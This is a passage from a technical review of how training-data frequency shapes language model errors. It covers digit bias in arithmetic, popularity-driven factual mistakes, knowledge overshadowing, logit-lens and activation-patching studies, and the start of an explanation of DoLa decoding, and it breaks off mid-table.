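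Jeripity Venkata measured a fact's popularity by Wikipedia page views and found that it had a smaller effect, which depended on the set-up. With no instruction about sources, every model except Llama accepted the false sentence at least 94 per cent of the time, even for well-known facts. Popularity mattered more once a model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. Claude then switched to the false answer for 95 per cent of obscure facts and 72 per cent of popular ones. The gap was 21 to 31 percentage points for GPT-5.5, Llama and DeepSeek, and almost zero for Gemini.

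Part of this gap may come from models sensibly accepting corrections to doubtful answers. The models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly without a document, and they were probably wrong or uncertain more often about obscure facts. The analysis did not control for whether the original answer was right, so it doesn't show how much popularity matters among facts that a model recalls equally reliably.

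Evidence from many other kinds of fact also suggests a modest role for frequency. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined a question's susceptibility as the average reduction in uncertainty about the answer A once the model sees a context C:

susceptibility = H(A) − H(A | C)

"Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models" measures how much context changes a model's answers about a subject. Its susceptibility score is zero if no context changes the answer distribution. The paper measured this score for 122 kinds of question, such as a country's official language. In Pythia-6.9B, the score had a rank correlation of −0.23 with how often the subject and answer occurred close together in the Pile. Context tended to change the model's answers less for more frequent pairs, but frequency left most of the variation unexplained.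 For open questions, whether the context mentioned the subject mattered more than whether it was assertive or negated.

So a model is most likely to follow the context when the instructions or wording point to it and when the prompt repeats or elaborates the claim. A fact's frequency in training matters mainly when those cues don't settle which to follow. In those cases, high frequency helps the model resist false statements about familiar subjects, but it also makes a familiar fact harder to update after the world has changed.

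## Digit bias: a corpus frequency that reaches the output

Arithmetic provides a more controlled test than contradicted facts of whether training frequencies reach the output, because an experimenter can choose problems in which every digit is correct equally often. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) used such problems and found that language models write small digits, especially 1, too often.

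### Benford's law and the training text

In many collections of real-world numbers, such as populations and prices, far more numbers begin with 1 than with 9. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed in 1881 that the pages of logarithm tables for numbers beginning with 1 were the most worn. In 1938 the physicist Frank Benford confirmed the pattern in more than 20 datasets. Benford's law gives the share of numbers whose leading digit is d:

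P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Benford's law holds when the logarithms of the numbers are spread evenly. For example, a town that grows at a steady percentage rate takes much longer to double from 10,000 to 20,000 inhabitants than to grow 11 per cent from 90,000 to 100,000, so its population begins with 1 for much longer than with 9. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) points out that the law can fail for small datasets, artificially generated numbers and numbers with built-in constraints.

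The same formula covers longer blocks of leading digits, as *Structural Foundations for Leading Digit Laws* (2025) explains. For example, the share of numbers that begin with 17 is log₁₀(1 + 1/17), or about 2.5 per cent. Adding up the shares of such blocks gives the frequencies of the second digit, which are far more even than those of the first.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
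|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading digit (%) | – | 30.1 | 17.6 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Second digit (%) | 12.0 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.5 |

Shao and colleagues counted digits in OLMo-mix-1124, the 22.4-terabyte training corpus of the open model OLMo2, and found that their frequencies closely follow Benford's law. But a model that writes numbers one digit at a time learns from every position, and the skew over all positions is milder than the skew in first digits. In four-digit numbers that obey the law, 1 makes up about 15 per cent of all digits and 9 about 8 per cent.

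### Arithmetic problems with balanced answers

The benchmark has seven tasks with more than 1,000 problems each, most of them adapted from a DeepMind mathematics dataset. The tasks are addition and subtraction, multiplication, division, evaluating a function, rounding a root to the nearest integer, solving a linear equation and continuing a sequence. The digits 0 to 9 occur equally often in the correct answers, and this holds within each task, according to the revised abstract of November 2025. A model that made no mistakes would therefore write each digit 10 per cent of the time.

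All six models tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12 per cent of the digits, while 8 and 9 appeared much less often than they should have.

The skew was stronger among the first wrong digits in the models' answers. For example, if the correct number is 5240 and the model writes 5241, the first wrong digit is 1. In Mistral-7B, these digits closely followed Benford's law.

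Shao and colleagues conclude that the models fall back on corpus frequencies when they are uncertain. But wrong answers could follow Benford's law for a purely arithmetical reason. Of the 81 products from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9, 18 begin with 1 and only three begin with 9. The benchmark's designers selected problems with balanced answers, but a model that misreads a number solves a different problem, outside that selection. Its answer will tend to begin with a small digit even if the model has no digit preference. Comparing the models' wrong answers with the correct answers to slightly altered problems would be a useful control. Separating the first errors by position would also help, because corpus frequencies are strongly skewed only for leading digits.

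This objection doesn't apply to a simpler experiment in the same paper, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to double the last number in a list. The model first had to copy that number, and it copied the digits 1 and 2 more accurately than 8 and 9. For example, when a list ended in 2.95, 1.81, 8.26, it gave the last term as 1.81.

The first-error analysis requires a model that writes one digit per token, so it leaves out Llama3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, which group digits. OLMo2-7B is also missing from the pruning experiments, but it is the only one of the six models for which the researchers counted digits in the model's own training corpus. Most of the evidence therefore compares some models' behaviour with another model's training text. This probably matters little if digit frequencies are similar across large web corpora.

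### The preference for 1 appears late

To find where in the network the bias arises, Shao and colleagues applied the logit lens to cases where the model was unsure which digit to write. They selected some of these cases by entropy, for example above 3.0 at layer 26. The maximum for ten digits is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the digits had fairly similar logit-lens probabilities at that layer.

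In the middle layers, the lens showed little preference for 1, even when the model eventually wrote it. The preference became strong only in the last few layers. Larger digits emerged earlier and more gradually. The researchers also tracked digits from layers where they had equal probability through the later layers, and 1 gained probability fastest.

The logit lens decodes early states poorly, so it could have missed an earlier digit preference. It is more reliable near the output, where few layers remain that could change the result, so the late rise of 1 is fairly secure.

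Gupta and colleagues found the reverse order for common tokens such as "the", which dominated the first layers. Here, a frequent digit gains its advantage at the end of the network, where few layers remain to correct it, so the digit bias does not look like an early guess that survived to the output.

The researchers next compared attention with the feed-forward blocks. They projected each component's output through the unembedding, ranked all vocabulary tokens and gave each digit i a selectivity score:

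selectivity of digit i = (sum of the ranks of all ten digits) / (rank of digit i)

If the ten ranks add up to 10,000, a digit ranked 10th scores 1,000 and a digit ranked 1,250th scores 8. In the middle layers, the residual stream's scores correlated strongly with those of the attention output. In the later layers, they correlated strongly with those of the feed-forward output and hardly at all with those of the attention output. This suggests that the digit bias comes from the late feed-forward blocks, although some correlation is inevitable because each block's output is part of the stream.

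Single neurons showed the same skew. When the researchers added up the selectivity scores of the feed-forward neurons for each digit, the totals had a correlation of 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the OLMo corpus. The result shows that neurons favour small digits, but it is weak evidence that they reproduce the corpus frequencies in detail, because there are only ten digits to compare and both sets of numbers fall from small digits to large ones. Even a straight line falling from 1 to 9 has a correlation of 0.86 with Benford's frequencies.

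### Pruning the neurons that favour 1

To test whether these neurons cause errors, Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01 per cent of feed-forward neurons that most favoured the digit 1. In Llama2-7B, that is about 35 of roughly 350,000 neurons. They did this only while the model was writing digits, and at those steps they let it choose only a digit. The table shows six of the 16 combinations of model and task. The last three columns are percentages of all problems, and the share of correct answers lost is calculated from the two columns beside it.

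| Model and task | Share of digit 1, before and after | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers lost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, evaluating a function | 16.3%, 11.2% | 1.36 | 1.13 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, evaluating a function | 16.5%, 14.9% | 3.49 | 2.27 | +1.22 |
| Gemma2-9B, evaluating a function | 13.7%, 12.4% | 1.69 | 2.09 | −0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rounding a root | 16.3%, 13.5% | 4.96 | 5.76 | −0.80 |
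| Mistral-7B, rounding a root | 21.6%, 10.7% | 0.35 | 0.43 | −0.08 |
| Mistral-7B, continuing a sequence | 11.9%, 10.7% | 0.54 | 1.96 | −1.42 |

Pruning lowered the share of 1 in all 16 combinations, so these neurons do contribute to the excess. It improved accuracy much less. In Llama2-7B's function task, it made about five correct answers wrong for every six wrong answers it corrected. The clearest case is Mistral-7B's root task, where the share of 1 fell almost to the ideal 10 per cent, but the model still couldn't calculate the roots and got fewer than 1 per cent of the problems right.

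Accuracy rose by an average of about 0.16 percentage points across all 16 combinations. The appendix gives different results for the same amount of pruning, with an average rise of about 0.01 points, and in four combinations accuracy rose in one set of results but fell in the other. Pruning therefore had no dependable overall benefit.

The intervention did correct some clear copying errors. One model miscopied 14100 as 14110 while solving an equation, and another wrote 1126 where the problem had 1026. Each had replaced a 0 from the prompt with a 1. Switching off the neurons weakened the preference for 1, and both models then copied the number correctly.

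Shao and colleagues consider such corrections unlikely to be coincidental. But they report no control, such as switching off random neurons or neurons that favour another digit like 7. Any small disturbance will correct some answers and spoil others, especially when a model fails most problems. The examples can't replace a control either, since suppressing 1 fixes errors where the model wrongly wrote 1.

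### How far the causal claim goes

In the paper's abstract, the researchers claim causal evidence that digit bias from the training text can affect a model's behaviour. In the limitations section, however, they write that they do not claim a causal relationship between digit frequencies in the corpus and biased output, because establishing one would require controlled changes to the training data.

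Claims about the corpus should be cautious, since the researchers intervened on neurons and not on training. Their experiment shows that certain neurons make the models write more 1s, and it suggests that these extra 1s cause a small number of errors. The evidence linking the corpus to the neurons is only correlational. A causal link is plausible because next-token training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data, but small digits may also be useful to a model for other reasons.

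Ranga (2026), in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, came closer to the missing experiment by training models from scratch on a synthetic language of numbers with known probabilities. The models learned many of these distributions but strongly favoured numbers that often occur inside other numbers, as 12 does in 3125. So the frequency of a string of digits in training can distort a model's probabilities. The experiment did not involve arithmetic, so it doesn't show that the distortion leads to wrong answers. Testing that would require training two otherwise identical models, one of them on text with rebalanced digits, and comparing their mistakes.

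### Newer models and other explanations

There seems to be no published replication of the digit-bias benchmark, or test of it on larger models or models released after 2024. Related work suggests that late neurons also influence which numbers newer models produce. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked Qwen3 models to pick any number from a range. When they switched off a single feed-forward neuron in the 30th of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers, the share of replies choosing 17 from the range 1 to 40 rose from 2 to 77 per cent. They also ran a kind of control that the pruning experiment lacks, switching off random neurons with output weights of similar size. None of the 100 they tested raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.003.

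Huang and Liu searched only the last quarter of the layers, so their result doesn't rule out earlier influences. They also don't establish where the preference for 17 comes from. Corpus digit frequency is an unlikely source, since it would favour 1 over 7.

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) also provides evidence against a digit prior that operates everywhere. Ansari calculated the exact probability that models from 18 families would give each integer when asked for a random one. The base version of OLMo2-7B, which was trained on the corpus that Shao and colleagues counted, came within 0.063 of a uniform choice, on a scale where 0 is perfectly uniform, whereas choosing from 1 to 9 with Benford's frequencies would give a distance of 0.27. Base models chose 1 and the maximum only 0.3 to 0.6 times as often as the average number in between.

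OLMo2 groups digits into larger tokens, so its result doesn't directly test a prior over single digits. But it shows that a skewed corpus doesn't necessarily produce a skewed output when the prompt calls for something else. Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, made the choices less uniform in all 15 pairs of models that Ansari could compare. A chat model's preference for certain numbers may therefore come from post-training rather than the original corpus.

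Researchers have found explanations other than digit frequency for arithmetic mistakes in stronger models. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add numbers with up to 100 digits. Two kinds of error explained 87.9, 62.9 and 92.4 per cent of these three models' mistakes, respectively. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. The other is a mistaken carry in a borderline case. In 10 + 19 = 29, for example, the units add up to 9, just short of a carry, so a model that carried a 1 anyway would write 3 as the first digit.

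A preference for small digits could still lead the model to write the lower of two candidate digits when a carry is borderline. If this happened often, digits one too low should clearly outnumber digits one too high. Bie and colleagues found that both errors were common, but they did not sort them by the digit the model wrote.

Smaller models also make errors that a preference for 1 doesn't explain well. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) examined 16,991 multiplication problems and found that small Qwen models' errors in the rightmost columns mostly preserved parity, with even digits replaced by other even digits and odd digits by other odd ones. Replacing the correct digit with 1 would change parity in more than half of errors if all digits were equally common, because five of the nine digits other than 1 are even.

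*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes many mistakes to attention that is too imprecise to pick out the right token among many similar ones. This is compatible with a late digit bias. When a model copies 14100, imprecise attention could leave 1 and 0 about equally likely as the fourth digit, and the late neurons could then make 1 more likely. If so, the frequency prior would have more influence on which wrong digit appears than on whether an error occurs, which would explain why removing the excess of 1s hardly improved accuracy.

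## Factual errors: does a frequency prior cause them?

A language model may name the wrong birthplace or film director because the wrong name was more common in its training text than the right one. If so, its wrong answers should tend to be names that were frequent in that text, and reducing its bias towards frequent names should restore correct answers.

Most behavioural studies measure how popular an entity is, not how often its tokens occur, so they provide little evidence about the token-frequency mechanisms at the output stage.

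### Are wrong answers more popular than right ones?

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked language models who directed a film, who performed a song and in which city a basketball player was born. They tested ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) and five Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia pages about it in different languages. The table covers only questions the models got wrong.

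| Question | Wrong answers more popular than the right one, five open models | Median popularity for ChatGPT: right answer, its wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Director of a film | 48–64% | 21, 5 |
| Performer of a song | 44–60% | 31.5, 39 |
| Birthplace of a player | 69–79% | 75, 186 |

If the right answer and the wrong one were two directors picked at random, the wrong one would be more popular about half the time. The film and song results are not far from that, and only the birthplace results are clearly above it. Errors also tend to occur on questions whose right answers are less popular, which makes it easier for a wrong answer to be more popular than the right one. When ChatGPT named a song's performer correctly, the performer's median popularity was 64, compared with 31.5 when it failed.

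The directors ChatGPT wrongly named in answer to film questions were mostly more obscure than the right ones, which is the opposite of what a frequency prior would predict. However, it answered 94 per cent of the film questions correctly, so the few it missed may be unusual.

The birthplace errors look most like the effect of a frequency prior. ChatGPT's wrong answers repeated a few cities, with distinct answers making up only 13 per cent of them, compared with 79 per cent for films. But guessing a big city is sensible for a model that doesn't know the answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of players come from New York and 1 per cent from each of 90 smaller cities. A model that knows nothing about a player would be right 10 per cent of the time if it always answered "New York", but only about 1 per cent of the time if it picked one of the 91 cities at random. Every wrong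 "New York" answer would still name a more common birthplace than the true one. In this case the prior determines which wrong answer appears, but the model is wrong because it lacks the knowledge.

Ni and colleagues also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the model's answer. When the models gave wrong answers about films and songs, they were more confident if more articles mentioned both. But for the five open models, the median wrong answer about a film or song shared at most one article with the subject, whereas the median right answer shared at least 11. So most of these errors don't look like cases where a strong association with the wrong name outweighed a weaker one with the right name. The researchers describe their findings as correlational.

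### Knowledge overshadowing

An experiment that controlled the training data provides stronger evidence. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when two groups of facts share most of their wording but differ in frequency. In one example, five training statements about different events are each followed by the answer "Dubai", and a sixth by "Istanbul". When the researchers ask about the sixth event, the model may answer "Dubai", as if it had seen only the shared wording. They call this knowledge overshadowing.

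Their error measure corrects for how well the model learned the common answer:

R = P(common answer | rare prompt) / P(common answer | common prompt)

If m training statements have the common answer and n have the rare one, the relative popularity is P = m/n. The researchers trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, with ratios from 2:1 to 100:1, and found that errors rose with the logarithm of the ratio:

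R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

Here α and P_c are fitted constants. Each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount to the error rate. If the rate were 20 per cent at 5:1 and 30 per cent at 10:1, it would be 40 per cent at 20:1. The formula can only hold over a limited range, because at high enough ratios it gives error rates above 100 per cent.

Errors also rose with the logarithm of model size and with the share of the prompt that the two groups had in common. The researchers then fine-tuned existing models with up to 13 billion parameters on invented facts in ordinary English. The law fitted to the random sequences predicted these models' error rates with an average relative error of 8 per cent.

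According to the sample counts, the rare answer in the English datasets always had one training statement, while the common answer had between 2 and 100. The models therefore had the same opportunity to learn the rare fact at every ratio, so the extra errors must come from the growing number of statements with the other answer. This is good causal evidence that training frequency can produce factual errors, and the digit-bias research has no equivalent.

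However, this prior concerns which answer usually follows a particular wording, not which tokens are common in general. The datasets are also tiny, and nearly identical sentences with conflicting answers are probably rarer in real training text.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect in OLMo, an open model with a public training corpus. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model named two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Fei-Fei Li and a journalist. The researchers report 431 mentions on the male side in the corpus and none on the female side. Finding none in three trillion tokens suggests that their search missed a lot, especially since the model could name Li. These examples illustrate the idea but don't show how often the effect occurs.

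The researchers also tried to correct the errors. Their method finds the part of the prompt that the model seems to neglect, predicts again with that part hidden, and subtracts the second prediction from the first:

score(y) = log P(y | full prompt) − log P(y | prompt with the words hidden)

On one of the researchers' test sets, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 41.4 to 65.0 per cent. The main tests consist of cases where the usual answer is wrong, which favours any method that pushes away from it. However, they report that accuracy on ordinary knowledge and commonsense tests stayed about the same, which weakens this objection.

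*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of similar errors. A prompt can activate both a correct line of inference and a more familiar shortcut, and the model follows the shortcut if it was frequent enough in training. For example, a model told that a physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" may still choose Einstein over Fermi. The theory assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative likelihood of the two candidates, which guarantees that training frequency decides the outcome.

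Their own tests suggest that the prompt usually does shift it. In 500 everyday scenarios, each with a tempting but unworkable option, the error rate was 3.6 per cent for Gemini models, 8.8 per cent for GPT, 16.2 per cent for Claude and 36.4 per cent for DeepSeek. If frequency decided the outcome, they would have failed far more often. In a separate test, where models had to tell similar scientists apart, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent. Many of the errors occurred even though the model gave the relevant facts correctly when asked separately, so missing knowledge can't explain them all.

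### Errors that popularity does not predict

The popularity of a question's subject, as opposed to its answer, predicts some errors poorly. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted the wrong answers of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B by how much they depended on the subject of the question. They blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how far the output distribution moved. If it moved further than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated". One example is the answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city he has strong links to. Otherwise they called the error "unassociated", as when the answer is a plausible city for a person the model has no information about.

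The table shows how Llama-3-8B's answers varied with the subject's Wikipedia page views.

| Type of answer | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated error | 94% | 34% |

Unassociated errors become much rarer as subjects become more popular, as one would expect if they come from ignorance, but associated errors become more common. The researchers measured how well popularity alone separates errors from correct answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score for unassociated errors was 0.87 in Llama and 0.84 in Mistral, compared with 0.48 and 0.52 for associated errors.

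This result follows partly from how Cheang and colleagues define associated errors. They select errors that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do, and that dependence is itself more common for popular subjects. The result still contradicts the simple rule that models are reliable about famous subjects. A default seems more likely to operate in unassociated errors, because the model's state then mainly reflects the wording of the question and its output is spread over many candidates. The researchers did not test whether these answers favour frequent names.

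In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked Llama2-7B-chat for the same fact in different wordings and kept the facts it got right in one wording and wrong in another. This made it less likely that the errors came from not knowing the fact. They sorted about 200 of the errors by type and found no significant link between error type and the subject's popularity. Each of four popularity groups had 26 to 28 answers that named the wrong entity.

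They then decoded the layers with the logit lens. The right token ranked first at some layer before the output in 31 per cent of failed attempts and 78 per cent of successful ones, so in most failures the lens never ranked it first. When it did rank first, later layers could lower its rank again, and the late feed-forward blocks contributed most to this.

Under the tuned lens, wrong answers were often visible from the first layers, while right answers typically appeared around layer 20 of 32. For instance, when asked about the mathematician Isaac Barrow's field, the model replied that it was "not clear" from the information provided, and the tuned lens gave the first token of that reply some probability from layer 1 onward. This result comes closer than any other to linking an early guess with a wrong output.

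But the tuned lens can show this pattern even if the model makes no early guess, because the lens falls back on an average output in which the first tokens of generic replies rank high. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether removing the early guess would make the model answer correctly. Their result is equally compatible with an early default that survives because nothing displaces it and with a default that the model produces only at the end.

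### Answers that are readable but not selected

Ruscio and Thompson tested the role of frequency more directly, by changing the final state of models that had failed. They used PopQA, a set of factual questions with lists of accepted answers. Their eight main models, from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, have 1 to 8 billion parameters, and they repeated the study on five Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion. Each model answered 500 questions, each preceded by three solved examples. The eight main models got 14 to 28 per cent fully right.

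The analysis concerns the first token of the answer. A failure is a case where the correct first token does not have the highest logit among tokens that contain a letter or digit. Each main model had 358 to 426 failures.

To see whether the right answer was present earlier, the researchers applied three decoders to the layers between 40 and 90 per cent of the model's depth. They compared the right token's score with the scores of up to eight answers to other questions of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces, and called a failure "readable" if the right token scored highest. This comparison prevents a decoder from succeeding merely by detecting that the answer is a city.

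| Decoder | Failures with a readable right answer |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Tuned lens | 33–43% |
| Probe trained to recognise right answers | 27–31% |
| The same probe trained on random labels | 10–15% |

Random guessing among nine candidates would be right about 11 per cent of the time, close to the result for random labels. So a substantial minority of failures contain decodable evidence for the right answer. The three decoders often flagged different failures, and only 10 to 16 per cent of failures were flagged by all three.

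This evidence also affects the model's output. Removing the right token's direction from the middle layer where it was most readable lowered that token's final logit by 1.4 to 3.5 relative to its competitor's. Removing an equal amount in a random direction changed this difference by less than 0.1. The analysis identified questions by their text, so it may have matched some of these cases to the wrong layer, but the Qwen3 runs avoided that problem and gave similar results.

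### The selection margin

A token wins or loses by its selection margin, the logit of the right token a minus the logit of its strongest competitor b:

M = z_a − z_b

To find out how much of the margin has nothing to do with the particular question, Ruscio and Thompson split the normalised final state h into its average over all 500 questions, h̄, and the remainder for this question, Δh. Each token's logit then splits into an average baseline and an item-specific part, and so does the margin:

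M = h̄ · (w_a − w_b) + Δh · (w_a − w_b)

Here w_a and w_b are the two tokens' rows of the unembedding. The baseline acts as an output bias. Suppose the right answer to a question is "Turin", its strongest competitor is "Rome", and each is a single token. The figures are invented.

| | Average baseline | Item-specific part | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Turin" | 2.5 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| "Rome" | 4.0 | 9.0 | 13.0 |
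| Difference | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 |

The item-specific part slightly favours "Turin", but the baseline favours "Rome" by more, so the model answers "Rome". If the item-specific part were 12 instead of 9.5 for "Turin", the margin would be +1.5 and the model would answer correctly with the same baseline.

In the eight main models, the baseline favoured the wrong token in 67 to 82 per cent of failures. Averaged over all failures, it favoured the wrong token by 1.1 to 2.0 logits. Tokens' baseline logits correlated with their log frequency in a sample of Wikipedia text (0.50 to 0.57). Estimating the baseline from unrelated Wikipedia text gave similar results, so the baseline isn't specific to the questions.

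These figures support a link between token frequency and wrong answers, but they make it look stronger than it is. The competitor is by definition the incorrect token with the highest logit, and a high baseline helps a token reach that rank. The baseline would therefore tend to favour the competitor even if it played no special role in errors. Calculating the same percentage for correctly answered questions would show the size of this selection effect. A correlation of 0.5 to 0.57 also means that frequency explains only about a quarter to a third of the variation in the baseline.

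The baseline cannot explain every failure. In the other 18 to 33 per cent, it did not favour the wrong token. The margin was still negative, so the item-specific part alone must have favoured the wrong answer.

### Removing the frequency direction

To test whether frequency causes the failures, the researchers built a frequency direction from the unembedding:

r = Σ (f_w − f̄) w, summed over tokens that contain a letter or digit

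Here f_w is the log frequency of the token with output vector w, and f̄ is the average log frequency. They removed the component of the final state along r and checked which token then had the highest logit. After this removal, h · r is zero, so Σ (f_w − f̄)(h · w) is also zero, which means the edited logits have no correlation with log frequency across these tokens.

This moved the selection towards rarer tokens and usually helped the right one, but rarely by enough to correct the error. On average, it improved the margin by 1.07 logits more than a random change of the same size in Qwen2.5-3B, and by 0.29 more in Mistral-7B. An improvement of 0.8 in the "Turin" example would leave "Rome" ahead by 0.2. The edit also raises every other rare token, and one of those may end up with the highest logit instead.

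The table shows how often each edit ranked the correct token first. Two of the edits act on particular tokens. The "usual level" is the median among the model's correct answers.

| Change to the final state | Failures corrected, eight main models | Failures corrected, five Qwen3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the frequency direction | 1.7–5.4% | 0.7–1.1% |
| Random change of the same size | 0.5–2.1% | 1.5–2.7% |
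| Set the competitor's support to its usual level | 2.6–7.6% | 1.2–5.9% |
| Set the right answer's support to its usual level | 83.0–92.2% | 47.0–85.4% |
| Set both | 85.6–96.7% | 67.3–91.5% |

In the Qwen3 models, removing the frequency direction did no better than a random change. These results are strong evidence that a general preference for common tokens does not cause most of the errors. Weakening the preference for the digit 1 also hardly improved arithmetic.

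The edit counts all tokens equally, and most of them were never plausible answers, so common city names could keep an advantage over rare ones even after the overall correlation with frequency is gone. The frequency estimates are also rough for rare tokens, because the Wikipedia sample contains at most about two million tokens. The experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of token frequency neurons, which adjust the output differently from prompt to prompt.

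The percentages also cover only failures, so they don't show how many correct answers the model would lose without the frequency direction. If the preference for common tokens is good calibration, removing it could do more harm than good.

### Raising the right answer's support

The edit that worked changes how far the final state points towards the right token. If u_a is that token's output vector scaled to length 1, the support for the token is h · u_a. The researchers replaced it with the median support T that right tokens had in the model's own successful answers:

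h′ = h + (T − h · u_a) u_a

A random change of the same size corrected at most 0.6 per cent of failures in the main models.

The high success rate is less surprising than it looks, because the edit gives the right token as much support as right tokens normally have when they win, whether or not the model knew the answer. It should work equally well for an arbitrary wrong city. In fact, readable failures were somewhat harder to correct than unreadable ones. In pairs of failures with similar starting margins, the edit corrected the readable one 7 to 16 percentage points less often under the logit lens.

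When the edit fails, it is mostly because the output vectors of related tokens point in partly similar directions, so raising one token's logit raises the others too. If the output vectors of "Turin" and "Rome" have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.3, raising the logit of "Turin" from 12 to 15 also raises that of "Rome" by 0.9, from 13 to 13.9, and "Turin" overtakes it. If "Rome" had started at 14.5, it would reach 15.4 and stay ahead. Ruscio and Thompson calculated in advance which failures had a competitor strong enough to stay ahead. These made up 7 to 16 per cent of failures in the main models, and the edit corrected none of them.

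Setting the competing token to the strength that right answers normally beat corrected at most 7.6 per cent of failures. A third token may sometimes have won instead, but the result suggests that in failed answers the right answer is exceptionally weak, while the competitor is usually not exceptionally strong. A frequency advantage of one or two logits can then decide the outcome when the two are close, but in most cases the gap is too large for removing that advantage to change the winner.

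An early version of the study reached a different conclusion for some models. Its code applied the final normalisation twice, and for Qwen2.5-3B the resulting logits matched the model's top-1 prediction in only 16 per cent of test cases. That version reported that raising the right answer's support almost never helped this model. In the corrected version, raising it works for 90.7 per cent of the model's failures, although the prompts and the set of failures also changed.

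### Two phrasings of one question

A model sometimes answers a question correctly in one format and wrongly in another, for example when "Q:" and "A:" replace "Question:" and "Answer:". The fact, the right answer and that answer's token frequency are the same in both formats, so the difference must come from how the model processes the prompt.

Ruscio and Thompson tried four formats and found 18 to 45 such pairs in each main model. They ran the successful version, saved its activations at the last position, and copied them into the failing version. The model then computed the remaining layers as usual. As a control, they copied activations from a successful answer to a different question.

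| Activations copied | Right first token, same question | Right first token, different question |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the last quarter of the layers | 56–89% | 0–12% |
| Feed-forward outputs in the last quarter | 50–90% | 0–10% |
| Attention outputs in the last quarter | 24–64% | 0–36% |

By three-quarters of the way through the network, the successful version's state usually contains enough support for the right answer to win. The failing version lacks that support before the final layers begin, so a preference that acts only at the output can't be the whole cause. Copying attention and feed-forward outputs from a band in the middle of the network also worked in 39 to 74 per cent of cases. The experiment doesn't show where the support first arises.

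The late feed-forward blocks seem to either help or hinder the right answer. Copying their outputs from a successful run can restore it, but in Jiang's experiments on Llama 2, these blocks pushed it down in failed runs. Late attention did clearly better than its control in only two of the eight models, though with so few pairs per model, a moderate effect in the others could have gone unnoticed.

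The pairs are also a small and favourable sample. They make up about 4 to 9 per cent of the questions searched and include only facts the model can recall in at least one format. In many of the remaining failures, the model may never have learned the fact.

### Why the edit is not a remedy

An experimenter must already know the right answer to raise the model's support for it, and so doesn't need the model to produce it. Applying the same edit to a wrong candidate would make the model give a false answer. Copying activations from a successful phrasing has the same problem, because the experimenter must know which phrasing succeeded.

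The edit also affects only the first token. When the researchers applied it during generation and let the main models continue, the first token was right in 83 to 93 per cent of former failures, but the full answer was right in only 31 to 38 per cent. In the Qwen3 models, the full answer was right in 21 to 37 per cent of cases. A model made to begin with "New" may still write "New York" when the answer is "New Orleans".

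A usable correction would have to identify the undersupported answer from the model's own activations, without access to the right answer. Decoding methods that subtract early-layer predictions from the output are attempts to do this.

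## Subtracting early-layer predictions from the output

The best-known method of this kind is DoLa, short for "Decoding by Contrasting Layers". Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) started from earlier evidence that later layers add most of a model's factual knowledge. They reasoned that a token whose probability rises between an early layer and the output is more likely to reflect knowledge than one that was probable all along. In their example about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has about the same probability at every depth, while the correct answer, "Olympia", becomes more probable in the upper layers. The method did not specifically target token frequency, since "Seattle" is a plausible wrong answer rather than a common token like "the".

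### How DoLa scores a token

DoLa leaves the model's weights alone and changes only how it picks the next token:

1. Decode a set of candidate layers with the model's own output head, as the logit lens does.
2. Choose the candidate layer M whose distribution q_M differs most from the output distribution q_N.
3. Discard every token with less than a tenth of the top token's output probability.
4. Give each remaining token the score log q_N − log q_M.

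Step 2 measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. The candidates are the even-numbered layers in one range, or "bucket". For the 32-layer LLaMA-7B, the buckets were layers 0 to 15 and 16 to 31, where layer 0 is the embedding. For most tasks, the researchers chose the bucket by testing each one on validation questions. They also penalized tokens that had already appeared, because DoLa tends to produce repetitive text.

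In this example, with invented figures, the prompt is "The Statue of Liberty stands on".

| Token | Output probability | Early probability | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
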